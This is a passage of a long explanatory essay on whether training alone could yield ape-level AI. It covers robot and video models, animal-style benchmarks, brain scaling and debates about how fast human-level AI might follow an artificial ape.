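DiscoRL's designers had the agents make some predictions with no assigned meaning, and its search for a learning rule found uses for them. Some came to anticipate large rewards, and others anticipated how random the agent's own choices were about to become. The search also used gradients, which carry much more information than selecting the best candidates, so counting one choice per generation underestimates what such a search can learn. But people still decided that agents should make predictions, that gradient descent should update the agents, and what the rule's inputs and outputs would be, so the search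 found its new rule within a framework that researchers had spent decades developing.

Byrnes also expects machine-designed learners to run slowly. If a learner needs to sort a list and its developers gave it no built-in way to sort, its network has to imitate sorting by multiplying large tables of numbers. He thinks this could make the learner many orders of magnitude slower than a program with the right operations built in. A critic replied that a network designed to suit its hardware should lose much less than a factor of ten in speed on almost any useful task. Both figures were guesses, but the disagreement matters because slower learners also increase the compute needed for the outer loop.

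### When one training run produces a learner

DiscoRL counts as training because it adjusts a single network by gradient descent instead of breeding competing rules. This holds even though the network is itself a learning rule and the method has an outer loop spanning many short agent lifetimes. AlphaEvolve is evolution-style search because it does breed competing programs, even if a run tests only a few hundred of them. The classification doesn't depend on how much computation a method uses.

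Training can also produce a network that learns new tasks without a separate learning rule. Clune describes experiments with recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries over from one moment to the next. Researchers train such a network on many related tasks and then freeze its parameters, so it can learn a new task only through changes in its activity. On simple tasks, these networks learned when to explore and when to stick with what worked. Clune notes that this resembles how evolution produced animals that learn quickly, but that the outer loop, the training across many tasks, doesn't have to be evolution. The in-context learning that Karpathy attributes to language models works in much the same way.

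The largest experiments of this sort come closer to the life of an animal. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes agents that learned in a vast set of computer-generated 3D tasks. They had to find their way across varied terrain by sight, and move and combine objects to reach a goal. A program chose steadily more complex tasks as training went on. Afterward the agents could handle new goals and new rules for combining objects. Choosing the tasks this way served part of the purpose of an outer loop without needing to breed thousands of learners.

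A network still loses what it has stored only in its activity when that activity is reset, but meta-learning may help with this too. Clune and his colleagues built networks in which some neurons control how fast other connections learn, and trained them to learn new things without overwriting old ones. One version learned 600 tasks in a row.

These systems become good at learning tasks like the ones they trained on. To get an ape's general intelligence this way, developers would need tasks about as varied as the problems an ape meets, including some with long-delayed rewards. With such tasks, one training run might achieve as much as many generations of evolution, but evolving more candidates is unlikely to help if their environments stay narrow.

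## How trained systems perform on the abilities of animals

Researchers have tested trained systems on many animal abilities, such as handling unfamiliar objects, keeping track of hidden ones and finding their way around a new place. The tests rarely include apes, so most compare the systems with people, rodents or other machines. The systems also received different amounts of human help, which matters as much as their scores when judging what training alone can achieve.

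### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The newest results come from robots. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Such models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Most follow a design that Google introduced in 2023 with RT-2, which began as a network trained on text and images from the internet. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Understanding AI) reports that RT-2 could move a can of Coke to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she had never appeared in its robot data.

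kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that Google tested the new model on 200 tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and measuring out liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. In a pilot project for Mercedes-Benz, robots picked car parts out of shared containers and laid them in trays in the order the assembly line needed, with a success rate of 96%. That job is repetitive, so it tests reliability more than the ability to cope with something new.

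In September 2026, the robot company Figure ran a test closer to an animal's situation. Humanoid robots running its Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed in 30 homes that were not used in their training. They finished the whole chore in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure said the robots could recover from mistakes without direct human help, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

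This partly meets the embodied criterion, which measures how well a machine with a body copes in a changing world. But Figure had trained the robots on the same chores elsewhere, and people decided which chore each robot should do. A chimpanzee has to find out for itself what is worth doing and keep itself fed and uninjured for years.

Figure also trained a version of the model without the recordings of human behavior, keeping the other training conditions the same. That version finished only 9% of trials. Most of the robots' success in new homes therefore depended on those recordings, which the experience-only reading of "training alone" excludes.

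### Using a banana as a brush

A robot model called GEN-1.5 has done something more like an ape's use of tools. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes how researchers taught a robot to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it used its other hand to push the blocks onto the pan, then tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use a banana or a dustpan for this task.

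The same model can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. A person does the task once with a pair of simple grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's parameters. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the robot averaged 59% success across ten tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar. The average rose to 83% after ten steps of gradient descent on about 50 demonstrations of each task, or five minutes of data.

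Like in-context learning in language models, this ability seems to have come from training on a large and varied set of examples. The developers did not use a meta-learning loop or any other method aimed at producing it.

Of all these systems, GEN-1.5 comes closest to meeting the learning-speed criterion, which compares how many attempts a machine and an ape need to learn something new. However, the robot learns quickly from demonstrations, and chimpanzees are bad at that kind of learning. They rarely copied the demonstrations Herrmann's team gave them, and a chimpanzee facing a new puzzle box gets none. A fair comparison would give the robot a new box without a demonstration and count its attempts. Li also reports the company's view that a demonstration mostly helps the model do something it can almost do already.

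In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier robot model of the same name, including on tasks that nobody had deliberately trained it on. They built it by taking a network pretrained on images and text and training it on robot demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people and material from the web. Success rates were often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on tasks that were new or new to that particular robot.

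Ai and colleagues also found that leaving out the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks made the model much worse at new tasks than leaving out a random fifth did. This supports the idea that variety can replace some of what an animal inherits. Variety also makes it hard to judge whether a task is really new, because the training data included so many scenes and actions that the researchers couldn't always tell whether it contained something similar. The same problem arises with apes, since an adult chimpanzee has handled thousands of objects before it sees its first puzzle box.

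### Keeping track of a hidden object

Herrmann's chimpanzees usually kept track of food hidden under a moving cup, which requires remembering something out of sight. Researchers have asked whether a network can learn abilities like this from video alone.

The best-known attempt is V-JEPA, a line of video models based on ideas from LeCun. One network, the encoder, turns each part of a video into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, predicts the numbers for parts the researchers have hidden. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) borrows a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events, and uses the predictor's error as a measure of surprise. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, the error should be larger than if the ball reappears.

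A later version, V-JEPA 2, seems to do well on this kind of test. On the IntPhys-2019 benchmark, which pairs possible videos with impossible ones, its error was larger for the impossible video in 84.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) checked whether the model was keeping track of the hidden object. They made pairs of simple animated scenes in which a moving ball either continued or vanished inside a hidden strip of the picture. They compared the predictor's output for the strip with the encoder's description of each version.

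Just after the ball entered the strip, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, it was closer in none of them. The model did better with a ball that had stopped moving, but its prediction was still closer to the version with the ball in only 41% of scenes on average. Copying the last visible image would have scored 97% or 98%. When a box closed over the ball and carried it along, much as in the cup task, the predictions didn't favor the ball's presence at all.

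The result depends partly on how much of the surrounding picture the model receives. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of it, as V-JEPA 2's developers had done in training, one of the three model sizes kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds. A five-month-old infant already expects hidden objects to go on existing.

The failure was easy to correct, though. After 3,000 more training steps on animated scenes with boxes, the share of scenes in which the predictor favored the hidden ball's presence rose from 5% to 100%. Its score on IntPhys-2019 also rose, to 93.3%, but so did the scores of models trained on similar scenes without boxes. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers hidden objects.

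Xie and Alanwar had to design the box scenes by hand, which gave the model a specific expectation about containers. It's not clear how far such training generalizes. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) ranks a video model trained for object permanence against 13 others. The model came first on scenes where something blocks the view of a stationary object, third on objects in containers, and only eighth on collisions. *WorldBench* (2026) tested five models that answer questions about videos. All five did worst on object permanence and best on motion, perhaps because their training data contained more examples of motion.

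### Learning to see from one child's videos

Learning other aspects of an animal's grasp of the physical world takes surprisingly little experience. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children between about five months and five years old. The network received one image and a tenth of another taken a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the second image. To do this, it had to infer what was in the scene and how things were moving.

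The researchers then used the predictions to extract other information, for which the network had received no labels. For example, they found the edges of an object by shifting a small patch of it in the input and looking at which other parts of the predicted image moved with it.

A network trained on videos from 34 children judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and came close to specialized systems at tracking moving points and separating objects. It was also nearly perfect on most tests of predicting what happens when a hand pushes an object or removes its support. V-JEPA 2 did much worse on those physical tests when the researchers trained it on the same videos. A network trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well as the one trained on videos from all 34.

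These results are among the best evidence for the experience-only reading, since the training used neither text nor labels. But people supplied the procedures for reading out depth, motion and objects. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have built similar procedures into the brain, and that these would take up little room in the genome. The videos also came from human children, who were already choosing where to look and what to pick up, so some of their evolved prior shaped the data.

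Neither this network nor V-JEPA 2 acts, so they can meet the laboratory criterion only on tests that involve watching. Aw and colleagues didn't test object permanence, because a network that receives only two images can't store a memory of a hidden object. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), a critical opinion paper, suggests a broader limit. Animals also learn about weight and force by pushing, lifting and dropping things.

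### Animal experiments and games on a computer

Language models can now control characters in simulated worlds, though results vary greatly with the kind of world. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports how ten leading models did on 157 tasks, many of them in simulated homes. The best model, Astra, solved 126. Only eight tasks were solved by all ten models, and seven of those came from a simulator that represents the home in symbols. This is consistent with the models being better at deciding what to do than at seeing and moving.

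Astra's failures were also concentrated in a few tasks. Thirteen tasks accounted for 81.7% of the word-pieces it used on failed attempts, and eight tasks about sitting accounted for 63.7% on their own.

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with laboratory animals. It turns nine classic experiments on rats and mice into text maps made of keyboard characters. Like a rat, the model receives no explanation of the task and has to discover what earns a reward. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for an agent that moved at random. In one maze, where the animal has to remember which arms it has already visited, Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial, rodents in 70%, and GPT-4.1, an older model, in none.

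Bugaud's comparison does not show that language models have overtaken rats. Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published experiments with different procedures and measures of success. The map also makes the task much easier. In the original water maze, a mouse has to swim until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, then learn its position from landmarks. The text version marks the platform with a symbol, and a simple program that heads straight for the symbol succeeds every time. At most, the models meet the laboratory criterion on a version of the task that leaves out seeing, swimming and much of the searching.

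Video games include some of what the text leaves out. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent from Google DeepMind that plays 3D games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The developers started with a version of the Gemini language model, trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, and then trained it on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program could check.

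In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly matched experienced players who had the same time limits, though it did worse than they did at gathering resources and fighting. People did better without the limits, some of which were only three seconds long. The SIMA Team reports that the agent's abilities carried over to games it had never seen, including Minecraft and a Viking survival game.

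A survival game is closer to an ape's life than a text maze is, but the researchers gave SIMA 2 instructions and started it from saved points in the game, so they didn't test whether it could look after itself for weeks. SIMA 2 was also far from learning by experience alone, because it started with a language model and learned to move mostly from people.

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory that tests agents on problems taken directly from research on animals. An agent moves around an arena collecting colored balls, which serve as food, while avoiding hazards and getting around walls. The 900 tasks are divided into ten levels, which test abilities such as remembering where hidden food went and using objects as tools. In 2019, more than 60 entrants competed to train agents to solve unseen tasks.

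Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave 40 of the tasks to three language models and compared their results with those of 59 children aged 6 to 10 and the ten best agents from the competition. Overall, the children did clearly better than the language models. The models passed some of the easiest levels but almost none of the hard ones, and they never beat the competition agents, which had trained in the same arena.

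The three models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were among the best of 2024 but are now badly out of date. They were also at a disadvantage because a model that chose an action such as "turn 180 degrees" received only one image, at the end of the turn, and could turn past the food without seeing it. A new run with current models and finer control would be much more informative.

### Learning that lasts

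A chimpanzee keeps the skills it learns, but GEN-1.5 retains what it learns from a single demonstration only while the demonstration stays in its input. The ten steps of gradient descent do change its parameters, but the 83% success rate measures only the new task, so it doesn't show whether the model keeps its older skills.

Ai and colleagues found a way to make lasting changes to π0.7 with little effort. A person talked the robot through an unfamiliar job step by step, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The developers then used those instructions to train a second model to provide them in the person's place. With this model, the robot did the job about as well as it had with a human coach. People still had to work out the steps and run the training.

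The SIMA 2 agent can train in a new game world by attempting tasks that one Gemini model proposes and another scores, then learning from the results. The SIMA Team reports that the agent learned new skills this way without any human demonstrations from that world. A young animal that plays with objects also sets its own tasks, but it has no separate system to score its attempts.

A network that learns new things one after another also risks catastrophic forgetting. Aw and colleagues tested for this by showing their network one child's videos once, in order of the child's age, shuffling only clips from the same short period. The network did about as well as one that saw them in random order. This is encouraging, but one child's days are similar, so later videos probably kept refreshing what the network had learned from earlier ones.

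Researchers haven't settled how well the large models avoid forgetting. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) examines whether language-model agents lose abilities as they adapt, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well such agents learn from long experience. For robots, *FAN* (2026) proposes a method of continual adaptation and cites several others from the same year. The title of one paper it cites calls robot models "natural continual learners" if they train by reinforcement learning.

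Keeping more of the past in a model's input does not necessarily give it a better memory. When Bugaud let a small language model see its last ten steps instead of only the latest one, its success rate fell from 57.0% to 26.7%, though the runs were short and the figures are rough.

### Hours of experience

If a chimpanzee is awake for half of the 12 years it takes to grow up, its childhood contains:

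12 years × 365 days × 12 hours ≈ 53,000 hours

The machines' experience ranges from a tiny fraction of this to many times as much:

| Experience | Hours | Share of a chimpanzee's waking childhood |
|---|---|---|
| One child's videos, used by Aw and colleagues | 132 | 1/400 |
| Data from mobile robots in real homes, used for π0.5 | 400 | 1/130 |
| Videos from 34 children, used by Aw and colleagues | 868 | 1/60 |
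| Recordings of people handling things, used for GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | About 10 times |

π0.5 is a predecessor of π0.7, and its developer, Physical Intelligence, added data from other robots, spoken instructions and the web to those 400 hours. GEN-1 is the predecessor of GEN-1.5. According to Generalist AI, its pretraining used no robot data, and it then needed only about an hour of robot data for each of the results that the company showed.

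Developers can collect such recordings very quickly. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people around the world upload 30 minutes of video of themselves every second through the company's app. That is about 43,000 hours a day, more than three quarters of the waking hours in a chimpanzee's childhood. Every 1,000 hours of video contain 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places.

The robots' training hours are not equivalent to a chimpanzee's hours of experience, because a chimpanzee feels what it touches, tries things for its own reasons and sees the results, while most of the robots' hours show somebody else succeeding. But the robots' hours include a far greater variety of objects than any one chimpanzee sees. The table suggests that the amount of experience needed depends on the ability. At least with the right training method, a system can learn to judge depth and predict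 the result of a push from less experience than a chimpanzee gets in childhood. Learning to handle many kinds of objects has so far taken much more.

### Simulated bodies, clumsy hands and scarce data

Some people will object that these comparisons are unfair to the machines, partly because of their simulated bodies. The agent in Animal-AI is a ball, which can push a block but can't pick up a stick. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) presents a version of the arena in which the agent has limbs, so it can move more like an animal. Simpler bodies are good enough for testing memory or navigation, but they can mislead anyone who takes success as evidence of skill with objects, or takes failure caused by poor controls as a lack of understanding.

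Robots' hands are a more serious problem. All the arms in the π0.7 experiments end in a gripper that opens and closes like a pair of pliers, which is far less capable than a chimpanzee's hand. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with people controlling the same robot, which helps separate the limits of the hand from those of the software. They asked ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, to fold a shirt using a large two-armed robot. None of the operators had tried the task on that robot before, and π0.7 had received no data on folding laundry with it. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time.

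The model also adapted the movements it had learned on a smaller robot. People using the small robot tended to tilt its gripper to pick up the cloth, but on the large one the model gripped from straight above, which suited the longer arms better. On this task, better software than π0.7 might not help much until the robot has better hands. It's unknown whether hardware also explains the 44% of trials that Figure's robots failed in strangers' homes, because nobody has published the score of a person controlling them there.

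Robot hands are improving too. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls a robot's whole body, including its fingers. A robot that can tie a bow and use a pipette has fingers dexterous enough to use a stick.

The remaining objection is that robots have had very little data to learn from. Language models had trillions of words on the internet, but as *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* points out, there was no similar supply of data on how people handle objects. Generalist AI collected some by having people wear pincers that record their movements as they work. Li reports that average success on a group of simple tasks rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1, as the data passed half a million hours. If lack of data was the main obstacle, these robots should keep improving quickly.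 But a chimpanzee becomes good with its hands without half a million hours of recordings, so improvement from more data won't show that the robots learn as efficiently as an ape.

### Whether AI has bypassed animal abilities or still lacks them

Language models have achieved far more in mathematics and software, including Olympiad gold medals and programming jobs that take people hours, than any system has in robotics. The SIMA Team calls this a modern case of Moravec's paradox, in which summarizing the law is easier for AI than clearing a dinner table.

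A model that does well at reasoning and coding can still be very poor at examining a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests whether models can look around a picture as carefully as a person does, for instance to count the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which ranks high on tests of reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%.

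One interpretation of this contrast is that human text let these models advance without first acquiring the abilities of an ape. People who hold this view would expect progress in mathematics and software to continue whether or not anyone builds an AI that can do what a chimpanzee does.

On the other reading, animal abilities are the part of intelligence that AI still lacks, and mathematics and software are the fields where their absence matters least. Computers can check proofs and programs, but most other work involves noticing things that nobody has described and learning from mistakes that nobody has labeled. The results on pictures support this reading, because the models failed at counting the loops, which doesn't require a body.

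Both readings may be right about different kinds of work, since a plumber needs most of what an ape knows and a mathematician doesn't. Even if the second reading is right, training might still supply what is missing. V-JEPA 2 learned to expect a ball inside a closed box after a few thousand training steps, and training on recordings of human behavior raised the scores of Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%. In both cases, people designed or recorded the data for the purpose. A young chimpanzee has to find for itself the experiences it learns from, and robots haven't yet been shown to do this across nearly as wide a range of problems.

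## How large the step from ape to human is

The smaller the step from ape to human, the more of the difficulty of human-level AI lies in reaching the ape. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people wrongly imagine a mouse and a chimpanzee to be about as far apart as an ordinary person and Einstein. By almost any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution in between, the two animals are vastly further apart than the two people. If so, an AI could take decades to get from mouse to chimpanzee and then pass through the whole human range very quickly.

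That comparison leaves out the step from chimpanzees to humans. Some researchers think humans differ mostly in having more of the same kind of brain. Others point to an innovation older than either species, or to knowledge people inherit from earlier generations. All of these could have played a part, but the forecast depends on which mattered most.

### More of the same brain

Shulman made the case for scale to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Human brains are more than three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and human childhoods are longer. An AI developer does something similar by training a larger model for longer, which has repeatedly produced new abilities.

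*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. Goriely argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the human figure could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, which is about 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate.

Primates can have so many neurons partly because they pack them efficiently. Within a group of related animals, brain mass tends to grow as a power of the number of neurons:

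brain mass ∝ neurons^a

The exponent, a, is about 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates, according to figures Shulman takes from *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2007). For the cortex alone, *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* gives 1.65 for rodents and 0.97 for primates.

The rodent and primate scaling rules give very different masses for large brains. A golden hamster's brain weighs about a gram and has about 84 million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the human total. If it grew to the human number of neurons by the rodent rule, its mass would increase by a factor of 1,000^1.6, to about 63 kilograms. With the primate exponent, it would reach only about 2 kilograms, not much more than a human brain.

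The human brain fits the primate pattern well. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes it as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the human ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is as expected for a primate, and is not the highest among primates.

Shulman argues that even if bigger brains and longer childhoods are enough, few animals evolve them because most are too likely to die before a long childhood ends. If a small mammal has a 50% chance of dying in any three months, half of the young will survive a three-month childhood, but only 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, will survive one of 30 months. An AI in training doesn't face this risk, so making its training run ten times as long costs only about ten times as much.

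Shulman therefore considers animals badly undertrained. DeepMind's research on balancing a model's size against its training data (Chinchilla scaling) would imply many millions of years of education for a human-sized brain. He grants that brains currently learn more efficiently than AI models. Still, if he is right, developers who had built something like a chimpanzee's brain could make it more capable than any chimpanzee just by training it for longer.

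On his account, our ancestors escaped the trap by entering a niche that rewarded learning. They had hands to put ideas to use, and they lived among others who had plenty to teach. Bigger brains led to better tools and teaching, which in turn made bigger brains more worthwhile.

Raia and Melchionna review a set of new studies in *Evolutionary Pathways in Brain Morphology, Development, and Behavior in the Primate Lineage* (2026) and conclude that evolution reorganized primate brains as well as enlarging them. The precuneus, a region involved in mental imagery and the sense of space, is disproportionately large in humans. One part of the cerebellum expanded independently in several groups of primates, then further in apes and again in humans. Its relative size accounts for half of the variation in general intelligence between primate species.

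A study covered in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) found no relative expansion in the number of prefrontal neurons. This seems to weaken Yudkowsky's example of reorganization. He argued that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain.

In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate the effect of size alone by extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence in living people down to a chimpanzee's brain. This put the chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, equivalent to an IQ of 40. He had assumed that real chimpanzees would be far less intelligent than such an extrapolation predicts, and when they didn't seem to be, he took the scaling view more seriously. Yudkowsky objected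 that many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones.

The extrapolation also rests on a weak relationship between brain volume and cognitive ability. In a follow-up discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman cites a genetic correlation of 0.24 between the two. He suggests that other genes may affect attention, curiosity or the length of childhood, which would still fit an explanation based on model size, experience and rewards. He leans toward that explanation but says the evidence isn't conclusive.

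### An innovation older than apes

Yudkowsky's main argument against the scaling explanation concerns dinosaurs. If larger brains reliably made animals more intelligent, and intelligence was useful in most environments, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before primates did. A bigger brain would have used a smaller share of a large dinosaur's energy than of a primate's. He infers that later animals had better neural algorithms, which made each extra neuron more useful.

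Elephants present a similar puzzle, but it has a partial answer. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Shulman suspects that the neurons in the cerebellum control the trunk. An elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's.

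Shulman also thinks intelligence may benefit an elephant less than a person. Its correlation with success at work might be 0.6 for a scientist and 0.2 for someone doing simple manual labor. For an animal without hands it might be 0.1 or 0.05, which he takes to mean a benefit 4 to 10 times smaller. But elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people. If energy use grows with the 3/4 power of body mass, an elephant uses about 40^0.75, or 16, times as much energy, so a brain that uses a fixed amount of energy takes up a sixteenth as large a share of the elephant's total. The smaller benefit offsets most of this advantage. Shulman admits that his explanations don't fully satisfy him.

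The best evidence on when brains changed is *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022), which compared 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. It found that in more than 300 million years there were only four major shifts in how neuron numbers scale. These came with the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and a group of birds that includes parrots and songbirds. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has half as many neurons as a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird.

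None of these shifts separates humans from chimpanzees, so the timing fits Yudkowsky's view. But the shifts were in how many neurons animals have, so the crucial innovation may have been better hardware instead of a better algorithm. Kverková and colleagues suggest that animals could support more neurons once they became warm-blooded, because they were already using a lot of energy.

It would help to know how many neurons large dinosaurs had. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that body mass strongly predicts neuron counts in every group of animals studied so far, which supports relatively high estimates for *Tyrannosaurus rex*. If those estimates are right, some dinosaurs had plenty of neurons and never became like apes, which would favor Yudkowsky's explanation.

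In the 2021 discussions, Cotra first thought Yudkowsky was arguing for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. After he clarified, she restated his view as the claim that some innovation between dinosaurs and an early primate or bird had allowed those lines to scale better. Yudkowsky thinks 95% of what gave hominids their better returns should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He expects many smaller changes to brain circuits followed, and insists that human thought is more than "scaled-up chimpstuff".

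Cotra then asked why he still expected AI's equivalent of that innovation to come in the future. Researchers might already have made it when they invented neural networks, or in the 1980s with backpropagation, which calculates gradients through many layers. The transformer is a more recent candidate.

Her question has become more pressing since then. Yudkowsky said that if language models stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, that would suggest a larger difference in kind between humans and their ape ancestors. The models have kept improving with the same main type of network. But developers have also added a lot of reinforcement learning, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as more of the same. Success with text also doesn't prove that scaling these networks would give them an ape's abilities, such as learning lasting skills from their own actions.

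### Knowledge that outlives its discoverers

The cultural explanation puts much of the difference outside the individual brain. Pope argues that in most species nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, whereas humans pass some of it on. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates how much faster this makes progress. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation:

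1.2 × 10^9 updates × 1/10,000 ≈ 10^5

Culture would then advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genome, which updates once per generation. The figure is only illustrative, because a change in a brain and a change in a gene pool may carry very different amounts of information.

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that most of the gap opened after humans evolved. Early humans could probably have learned modern science if someone had taught them. He describes symbolic language and cumulative technology as steps from zero to one, which humanity has already taken and nobody can take again. Knowledge can also disappear, as in Shulman's example of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques.

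Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* why chimpanzees never developed much culture. One possibility is that culture isn't very useful until animals can copy one another accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts up to the first failure is:

1 / (1 − p)

That makes 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. So a slightly cleverer ape could accumulate far more knowledge, even if brains improved smoothly.

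Ngo gives a 40% chance that apes didn't develop cultural skills mainly because culture isn't useful enough to animals with their other abilities. He gives a 45% chance that culture would have been useful but evolution didn't directly select for it, partly because language needs both a speaker and a listener. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for apes to acquire. He calls these estimates very rough.

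Christiano favors the explanation based on selection. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for designing technology or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. But developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so they should find such improvements along the way. Ngo doubts this and gives only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change. He points out that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*.

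Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, rejects Pope's description of animals. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he points out that animals already pass on a good deal without genes, through teaching, imitation or structures such as beaver dams. In parts of a monkey's brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. Apes should therefore have been well able to copy each other long before humans appeared.

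Kulveit's alternative account is that culture became a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread between brains, varied and competed. It might have started with something small. He imagines a world in which repeating the right 128 bits casts a spell that makes an ancestor 50% fitter. Apes there could have been able to pass on the spell for millions of years without finding it. A reader objected that animals can't pass on general knowledge of the world without symbolic language. Another participant replied that language is the kind of innovation that could produce a sudden change. Kulveit thinks nobody understands the origin of culture well enough to rule out a similar jump in AI.

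### How soon human-level AI would follow

If scale explains most of the difference between apes and humans, human-level AI should follow soon after an artificial ape. A human childhood takes about eight times as much brain computation as a chimpanzee's. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would grow eightfold in about 16 months. Better algorithms could shorten the wait, and so could training the artificial ape for longer than any real ape lives.

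If apes already had the key innovation, most of the wait would come before developers built an artificial ape. Building one would be strong evidence that they had found the equivalent innovation, and the rest could go about as fast as on the scaling account. Cotra describes Christiano as holding a similar view of AI, in which major innovations come while systems are still weak and developers then spend a long time making systems larger and improving them in routine ways. He compares such innovations to the Wright brothers' airplane, which needed much more work before it was useful. Progress is more gradual on this view, though Christiano still expects it to accelerate once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky thinks the last stage could take years or only hours.

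Forecasts based on culture vary most. Our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. A population of machines with the equivalent of human brains but no teachers might need a similarly long period of discovery. Even if they thought a hundred times as fast as people, repeating all 300,000 years would take them 3,000 years. But developers have no reason to withhold what people already know. An artificial ape would soon have access to all that knowledge if it could learn language. Without language, it would remain at the level of an ape even if it used tools well.

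Vinding expects gradual change because human abilities depend on whole societies and their technology, so a better artificial brain wouldn't by itself outgrow everything around it. Pope also doubts that AI will repeat the human jump, since training already builds on what a network has learned. But Pope describes two other ways progress could suddenly accelerate: AIs might start doing much of the research on AI, or deliberately gather data that teaches them new abilities.

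It is also unclear how long machines would take to get through the human range. Vinding points out that computers could beat chess novices in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, after computing power had grown a millionfold. Christiano, however, estimates that DeepMind's programs put progress in Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Yudkowsky's view that the human range is narrow fits the history of Go better than the history of chess.

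### Why an artificial ape might seem worthless

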